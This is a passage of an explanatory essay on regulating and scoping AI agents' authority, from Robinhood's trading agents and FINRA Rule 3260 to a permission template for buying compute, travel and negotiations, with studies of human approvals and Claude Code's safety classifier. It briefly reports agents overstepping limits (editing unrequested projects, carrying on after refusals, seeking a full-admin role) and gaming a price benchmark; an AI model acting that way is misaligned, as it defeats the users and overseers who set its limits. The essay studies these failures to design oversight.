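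The answer is less clear if another customer gives the same instruction to a built-in agent. Robinhood lets customers choose an Anthropic model, so the two agents could run on the same model and make the same trades. But Robinhood selects the available models and connects them to its trading system. In the test version, it also supplied skills and tools and called the agent a "first-party experience".

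SEC staff treat a broker as exercising discretion when it chooses among trading algorithms or adjusts their settings, at least for reports on not-held orders. By analogy, a broker that supplies software to choose a customer's stocks may be exercising discretion. Robinhood can reply that the customer selects the model, sets the strategy and decides whether to approve trades. The employee agreement states that the customer directs the strategy and is responsible for the trades.

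The case for applying the rule depends on how the customer uses the agent. If approvals are on, the customer authorizes each trade and the agent has no discretion over what to trade. If approvals are off but the instruction is "buy $200 of Ford today", the agent has at most time and price discretion, if $200 counts as a definite amount. The case is strongest when approvals are off and the customer has asked for growth without naming a stock.

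Even then, the rule's wording would be a problem, because it requires the customer to authorize a "stated individual" and a program is not an individual. FINRA could require the firm to name an employee responsible for the agent, or it could amend the rule. It would be a poor solution to rule that no discretion exists because no individual exercises it, since a firm could then avoid the rule by replacing its brokers with software.

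If Rule 3260 doesn't apply, Robinhood's terms leave most of the firm's jobs to the customer:

| Job | A broker's employee chooses the trades | An AI agent chooses the trades, under Robinhood's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize the discretion | The customer names an individual in writing | The customer authorizes AI agents by creating the account |
| Accept the account | A partner, officer or manager accepts it in writing | The customer completes an online setup |
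| Review each order | A supervisor approves it promptly in writing | The customer approves it, if approvals are on |
| Look for excessive trading | The firm reviews the account frequently | The customer monitors the account |

The most serious loss is the review of trades for harmful patterns, because a customer may not recognize such a pattern in hundreds of small trades. Robinhood could do this review cheaply with a program that calculates how often each account turns over its money and pauses any agent that exceeds a set limit.

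Robinhood charges no commission on share trades, which removes the motive that led some brokers to trade excessively. But it describes its mission as becoming "the #1 place for active traders" and sells data subscriptions for agents for $5 to $30 a month, so it still has a reason to want customers who trade a lot.

Other duties don't depend on who chose the trade. Robinhood still owes best execution on the orders it accepts. The market access rule also requires the broker whose connection carries orders to an exchange to have controls against oversized and duplicate orders, which should stop some of a runaway agent's trades.

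Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of the Advisers Act, a broker with unlimited discretion over an account is acting as an investment adviser. Robinhood already has a registered adviser, which manages portfolios under the name Robinhood Strategies and owes its clients a fiduciary duty. A customer can ask that service to invest for growth. If Robinhood is right about its agents, a customer who gives the same instruction to an agent in Robinhood's app has no adviser.

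### FINRA, Congress and the SEC

FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists AI agents as an emerging risk. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert repeats the report's warning that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", but doesn't define "actual" or "intended". The difference matters for a brokerage account. An agent that tries to spend $2,001 from a $2,000 account exceeds its actual scope, and the broker can block it. An agent that puts the whole $2,000 into a single speculative stock may exceed only what the customer intended, which no account setting describes.

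The post is mainly about agents that brokers use in their own businesses, and it creates no new requirements. It adds that FINRA's rules are technology-neutral and still apply when firms use AI. This supports applying Rule 3260 to an agent that a broker supplies, but doesn't settle whether the broker or the customer is "using" the agent.

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about responsibility when brokers let AI agents trade for retail customers. Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee signed the letter, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They acknowledged that agents could help investors make faster and better-informed decisions, but asked what protections were in place and whether Congress needed to act.

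*Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), a press release from Rep. Bill Foster's office, adds that the letter sought clarity on the legal responsibilities of brokers, developers and even the agents themselves. The letter contained 13 questions and set a deadline of 31 July. According to Finder, the lawmakers argued that describing agents as third-party tools could let brokers sidestep the usual investor protections. That criticism applies more strongly to the built-in agents Robinhood announced three months later. Its October product page advertised those agents but also stated that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents that customers authorize.

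The lawmakers also worried that many agents trained on similar data might make the same trades at once and increase volatility. A limit on each account wouldn't prevent this, just as reviewing stop orders one by one can miss a chain of forced sales. The lawmakers urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive data.

The elmerdata.ai blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) reported finding no public reply from the SEC by 13 August. Finder's November page still described the regulatory framework as unfinished.

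Before Robinhood's launch, Atkins had signaled that he favored flexible regulation. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he praised the SEC's decision in the 1990s to let new electronic trading systems operate under the rules for brokers instead of the fuller rules for exchanges. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he has also named four areas for possible rulemaking, including how the definition of a broker applies to software people use to trade.

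A new definition would matter most to AI developers whose agents send customers' orders to a broker. It would do less to clarify the position of Robinhood, since it is already a registered broker. The SEC and FINRA would still have to decide whether to attribute a built-in agent's discretion to the customer who switched it on or to the firm that supplied it.

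## Does the trading model carry over to other agent tasks?

Trading shares is a small part of what people ask AI agents to do. Agents also order supplies, book trips, edit company files and negotiate contracts. The argument for writing their permissions like trading orders has five premises:

1. A principal can divide an instruction into terms that are fixed, terms that have a bound, and terms left open.
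2. Someone who does not trust the agent can check the fixed terms and the bounds.
3. A stated aim, a rule on conflicts of interest, a record and a benchmark can govern what the agent does with the open terms.
4. Someone can find abuse of the open terms at a tolerable cost.
5. All of this holds outside trading too.

### Premise 1: dividing the instruction

A share order involves six main decisions, and the name XYZ fully identifies what to trade because a company's ordinary shares are interchangeable. The instruction "Reorder the usual printer toner" is harder to divide into separate decisions. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that "usual" could mean the last cartridge the user bought, the one the user buys most often, or one from the employer's approved vendor. The agent might also choose a substitute, a new seller or overnight delivery.

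One answer is to forbid whatever the user hasn't mentioned. If the permission lists one product code and two sellers, a program outside the agent can refuse everything else. But a permitted purchase can still have a feature that nobody thought to rule out. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, also from a law firm, gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the traveler's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

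Booking sites could solve this by adding a default minimum connection time. Some of trading's defaults came from disputes like Manning's, which led to rules on whether a broker may trade ahead of a customer who never raised the subject. Other tasks that millions of people repeat can acquire defaults the same way, but a company negotiating its first partnership has few to rely on.

### Premise 2: checking the fixed terms and bounds

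A bound helps only if it limits the right quantity. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $500 on office supplies, and the agent buys a $30 cartridge bundled with a supply plan at $45 a month. The first payment of $75 is well within the limit, but after a year the user has paid $570. A cap on the total commitment would prevent this, provided the seller publishes the renewal terms in a form the checker can read.

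Access permissions can be too broad in a similar way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project. The agent also changed other projects, without breaking any access rule. The user could have given the agent access to only one folder, and 56.1% of survey respondents wanted finer controls of this kind.

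Narrow bounds help less when the agent can reach the same result by another route. A second interviewee refused several requests from an agent that was fixing a program. The agent stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish a rule against reading a password file from a rule against anything that requires the password. A program can enforce the first by blocking access to the file, but to enforce the second, someone has to work out what each later action depends on.

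Harm can also build up over many small actions. A running total catches 50 purchases of $20, but there is no similar unit for adding up the information an agent discloses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that a user may not be able to judge an action from the action alone. Suppose an agent tells a supplier in one email that the company is low on parts, in a second that its factory must restart on Monday, and in a third that its other supplier has closed. Each email looks harmless, but from all three the supplier can work out that it could charge the company much more.

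Trading firms handle part of this problem with barriers that keep one desk from learning about another's customer orders. A company could likewise withhold its stock records from the agent that writes to suppliers. But then the agent couldn't tell a supplier how soon the company needs the parts, even when that would help.

### Premise 3: governing the open terms

HSBC's own buying could move the rate that Cairn had agreed to pay. An AI agent can influence its benchmark even more easily if it collects the prices itself. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay less than the average of three quotes. The agent gets quotes of $50, $65 and $80, buys at $50 and reports saving $15, although a fourth shop was charging $42. The agent may have chosen expensive shops on purpose or stopped searching too soon.

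The user can fix this by having a separate service choose the shops and record their prices. That works for toner, but not for goods with no close equivalent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives designing a compelling logo as an example of a subjective task, which typically requires a person to say what they value and give repeated feedback. If one designer charges $600 and another $900, the difference doesn't show which logo was the better purchase.

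Conflict-of-interest rules also need some adapting. An AI agent has no shares of its own to sell ahead of the user's, but the company that runs it might earn a commission from certain hotels. The permission could ban such commissions, and an auditor with access to the company's accounts could check for them. If the permission only requires disclosure, the auditor also has to judge whether the commission influenced the choice. One booking is little evidence of that, but over 1,000 bookings the auditor could count how often the agent chose a hotel that paid commission when a similar one was cheaper.

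### Premise 4: finding abuse at a tolerable cost

Suppose an agent makes 500 purchases a month at $20 each, and 15 of them are wasted, for a loss of $300. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each purchase needs almost 17 hours. At $30 an hour, the review costs $500, more than the waste it could prevent. Reviewing a random sample of 50 purchases costs $50 and has about an 80% chance of including at least one of the wasted ones.

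That figure assumes the reviewer recognizes every bad purchase they see. If they recognize only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to just over 50%. Recognition was also the main difficulty in the Knight case, where FINRA's staff reconstructed dozens of trades but could not prove fraud.

Software makes records easier to keep, because an agent's search tool can save every option it returned. But people don't necessarily read them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A program can check the records instead and flag repeat purchases or prices far above a benchmark, but it has more trouble recognizing that a purchase wasn't needed.

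The person who bears the loss may also have no way to detect the abuse. According to Goodwin, US law presumes that a transfer from a consumer's account is authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Credit card customers can dispute goods they did not accept, and in practice the merchant then takes the loss. The merchant may never have seen what the customer permitted the agent to do, so merchants have a reason to ask for a signed mandate before they ship.

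### Premise 5: what trading has that other tasks lack

| | Share order | Computing capacity | Business trip | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main number | Price | Price per hour | Price, but timing and comfort also matter | None |
| Outside benchmark | Exchange quotes | Marketplace quotes and rental indexes | Fares for similar trips | Usually none |
| Standard goods | Yes | Nearly, once the buyer fixes the hardware and hours | Partly | No |
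| When a bad choice shows | Often the same day | When the job runs | During the trip | Perhaps years later |

Brokers also work within institutions that AI agents lack. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, identifies four differences between delegating to people and delegating to software:

- People carry legal and professional responsibility, and others can question or punish them.
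- They work at a pace that review procedures can match.
- An outsider who wants to manipulate them has to deceive them personally, while anyone who can influence an AI agent's inputs may be able to steer it.
- They often admit when they are unsure, while AI systems sound about equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

A contract can make the agent's supplier responsible, and a limit on actions per hour can slow the agent to a pace that people can review, though speed is often the reason for using an agent. People and AI systems express doubt differently, which affects how permissions should be designed. If an agent's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, the permission should require it to ask when certain outside facts are present, such as a non-refundable fare, and not only when its confidence is low.

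Tomašev and colleagues propose a more general solution. A principal should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and should otherwise keep dividing the task until each piece can be verified that way. A principal can divide a trip into a flight, a hotel and a transfer, but each booking can pass its check and the trip can still fail, for example if the flight lands at midnight and the hotel's front desk closes at eleven. A negotiation is harder to divide, because whether to accept a longer exclusivity period depends on what the other side offers.

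How much authority to give an agent therefore depends on the task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research available by the end of August 2026. It finds that the evidence that agents can act in more places is stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify what they do there. It recommends widening an agent's authority only where evidence supports it, including evidence that people can detect the agent's failures and recover from them.

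### A permission template

The template below has eight parts. Most come from trading rules, but the last column contains inferences that no trading rule supplies.

| Part | What the principal writes | Source in trading | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | The goods, quantity and parties | The definite amount and specified security in FINRA Rule 3260 | Add the features that make the goods usable |
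| Bounds | Limits on price, quantity and running totals | Limit orders and the market access rule | Cap the whole commitment, including renewals |
| Trigger | The event that starts the authority, and where to observe it | Stop orders and FINRA Rule 5350 | Have a service outside the agent report the event |
| Aim for the open part | What to pursue within the bounds, and the benchmark | Best execution, VWAP and implementation shortfall | Rank the aims or put a price on each |
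| Conflict rule | Whose interests come first | FINRA Rules 5320 and 5270 | Cover commissions paid to the agent's supplier |
| Expiry | When the authority ends | Day orders and the one-day limit in Rule 3260 | State what happens to orders still open |
| Record | What to save | Order tickets and Rule 606 reports | Include rejected options, and keep the agent from editing the record |
| When to ask | The events that return a decision to a person | Little: without discretion, a broker asks before every trade | Nearly all of it |

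A signed mandate can store the fixed terms, most of the bounds and the expiry in fields that a program checks before each action. The aim is usually still written as a sentence, which a reviewer interprets later.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a workable order of checks for deciding when an agent should ask. The system first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether the user could undo it. An agent could therefore reserve a hotel room with free cancellation but would have to ask before booking a non-refundable one.

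The next table applies the template to two tasks. In the first, a company tells its agent, "Rent four H100 servers for 48 hours this week, at no more than $18 an hour each." The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. In the second, a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference.

| Part | Computing capacity | Conference trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Four H100 servers for 48 unbroken hours, with no right for the seller to take them back | One traveler, Lisbon, the conference dates |
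| Bounds | $18 per server-hour and $3,456 in total | $1,800 in total, including bags; at least two hours for connections |
| Trigger | The company's code passes its tests | The organizers confirm the user's talk |
| Aim | The lowest price available this week | Arrive rested, then keep the cost down |
| Conflict rule | No payments from the marketplace to the agent's supplier | No payments from airlines or hotels to the agent's supplier |
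| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. | Two weeks before the conference |
| Record | Market quotes, saved hourly by a separate program | All search results, saved by the booking site |
| When to ask | If the agent has found nothing by Thursday noon | Before any non-refundable booking above $300 |

### Buying computing capacity

SF Compute, a marketplace for renting servers, already accepts orders much like share orders. Its *Create order* fields include the hardware type, the number of servers, the start and end times, and a maximum price per server-hour. An order for one type of hardware cannot fill with another. SF Compute cancels an order that doesn't fill immediately unless the buyer chooses to leave it open.

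Two of the options show why a price limit is not enough. If the buyer allows partial fills, the order may deliver fewer servers than requested or only some of the hours, possibly with gaps between them. An agent could buy 20 scattered hours at $15 and stay within every price limit, but a job that needs four servers for 48 unbroken hours couldn't use them.

The other option is a "callable" reservation, which SF Compute offers alongside its guaranteed ones. It lists the buyer's hours for resale at up to 1.2 times the buyer's maximum price. If the company's limit were $18 an hour, another customer could take the servers for $21.60. The company would receive the money, minus fees, but its job would stop. The fixed terms in the table exclude both options, and a program can check each by reading one field.

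The marketplace also lets the agent attach a unique key to each order, so that sending the same request twice doesn't buy the servers twice. But the agent could still place a second order with a new key, so the company needs its own running total that counts open orders as well as completed ones.

The company lets the agent choose the hours. SF Compute's *Get market quote* reports the highest bid and lowest offer for an exact period, along with the time of the quote, so a separate program can save the quote as a benchmark. Suppose the lowest offer on Monday morning is $16.20 per server-hour and the agent buys on Wednesday at $17.10. The 90-cent difference adds up to $172.80 over 192 server-hours. As with a not-held share order, this doesn't prove that waiting was careless. The benchmark would also be too low if the $16.20 offer covered only one server.

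Prices from the wider market would give a second benchmark. According to the Chinese news service 财联社's *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026), Carmen Li, who runs the data firm Silicon Data, said that for years two companies could pay very different prices for identical computing capacity without knowing who had the better deal. Silicon Data now publishes indexes of hourly rental prices. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, planned to launch futures on two of these indexes on 5 October, but The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have regulatory approval by then.

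*The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) reports that other exchanges and index providers are entering the same market, so the permission has to name the index it uses. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* warns that a futures contract with few participants has a price that is easy to move. A company that rents enough servers to move a price shouldn't use that price to judge its own agent.

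With those details settled, an outsider could check almost everything about the purchase except whether the company needed the servers.

### Handling travel

For the Lisbon trip, a program can check the budget, dates and connection time, but the aim, "arrive rested", is much harder to check. Suppose the agent finds two flights within the bounds, one that costs $640 and takes 14 hours and another that costs $790 and takes nine. The shorter flight fits the aim better, but the agent can't tell from the aim whether saving five hours is worth an extra $150.

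The user could put a price on travel time. At $40 an hour, the long flight costs the equivalent of $1,200 and the short one $1,150, so the agent should choose the short one. At $20 an hour, the figures are $920 and $970, so it should choose the long one. A checker can do this arithmetic, but most travelers have never worked out what an hour is worth to them, and they would also need figures for late arrivals, cramped seats and disliked airlines.

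"Handle my travel", with no destination, is a much broader instruction. The agent would have to decide which trips the principal should take as well as how to arrange them, and the principal hasn't filled in even the first row of the template. A budget and a list of forbidden bookings would limit the damage, but the right choice of trips would depend on work and family commitments that no booking record contains.

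### Negotiating a partnership

A company could tell its agent to seek a partnership with a named firm, accept no less than 30% of the revenue, and agree to no more than a year of exclusivity. A program could check a draft contract against both numbers. But the deal might also cover staff, patents, customer data and what happens if one side leaves. The agent could accept the other firm's terms on all of these to get 31% of the revenue. There may be no similar deal to compare it with, and the company might not discover the mistake for years.

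When an agent helps negotiate a contract with another firm, dividing its authority by stage works better than trying to set limits on every term. The agent may research the other firm and write drafts, but a person approves each draft before it goes out, and only a named director may sign. The company should tell the other firm that only the director may sign, because otherwise the agent's apparent authority could bind the company to a deal.

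An agent that can't sign contracts can still harm the company by revealing to the other firm that the company is short of money. Withdrawing an offer doesn't undo that disclosure.

### Approving every action

A principal could approve every action instead of writing a permission, but evidence from programming agents suggests that this protects people less than they might expect. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session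 and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

Approval requests can be uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 reported problems partly to requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In another 80, users had turned on automatic approval.

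Approving a plan may be a better use of a person's attention than approving each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step requests with one decision on an outline of the task. The programming agent Devin adds a second check when it has finished the code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual requests. Users may reject more plans only because plans contain more to disagree with, but plans also describe the task in terms the user recognizes.

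Written rules did even worse than individual approvals in one experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

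| How people controlled the agent | Share of the seven extra actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 59.6% |
| Decided only the cases that an automated reviewer sent to them | 53.9% |
| Set a standing rule for each of four categories | 39.6% |

The 35 people who set standing rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about an extra action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. For private data, "never" would have blocked every extra action without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 chose it.

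Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't require but many travelers would welcome. The categories were also broad. Someone who wouldn't accept "never spend money" might accept "never spend more than $300 without asking", which Yan did not test. Still, the result points to a risk in the last row of the template, because a principal who writes "ask" for everything difficult has gone back to approving individual actions.

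### Relying on the agent's judgment

A principal could also simply tell the agent to do what the principal would want. An agent with good judgment would reject the one-hour connection without a rule against it. The economic model of delegation supports this approach when the agent's interests are close to the principal's, because most of the benefit comes from letting the agent decide. But the principal rarely knows how closely their interests match, and an outsider has no written limit to check the agent's actions against.

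Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier, a second model that reviews each action before it happens and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have caught 943. Anthropic sells the product it tested, but it compared the people and the classifier on the same commands.

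A classifier can also catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request.

The weakness is that two competent checkers might disagree, whereas a program that compares a price of $18.10 with a limit of $18 gives the same answer every time. Yan had a language model classify 20 software tools by what they could do, ten times each. The ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones got different action labels in different runs.

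People can combine these methods. Anthropic has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

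For the computing order, a program can enforce nearly all the terms, and a person needs to step in only if the agent finds nothing by Thursday. For the trip, a program can check the budget and a classifier can look for unusable connections, but the traveler should see the full itinerary before the agent pays for anything non-refundable. For the partnership, a person has to read every draft.
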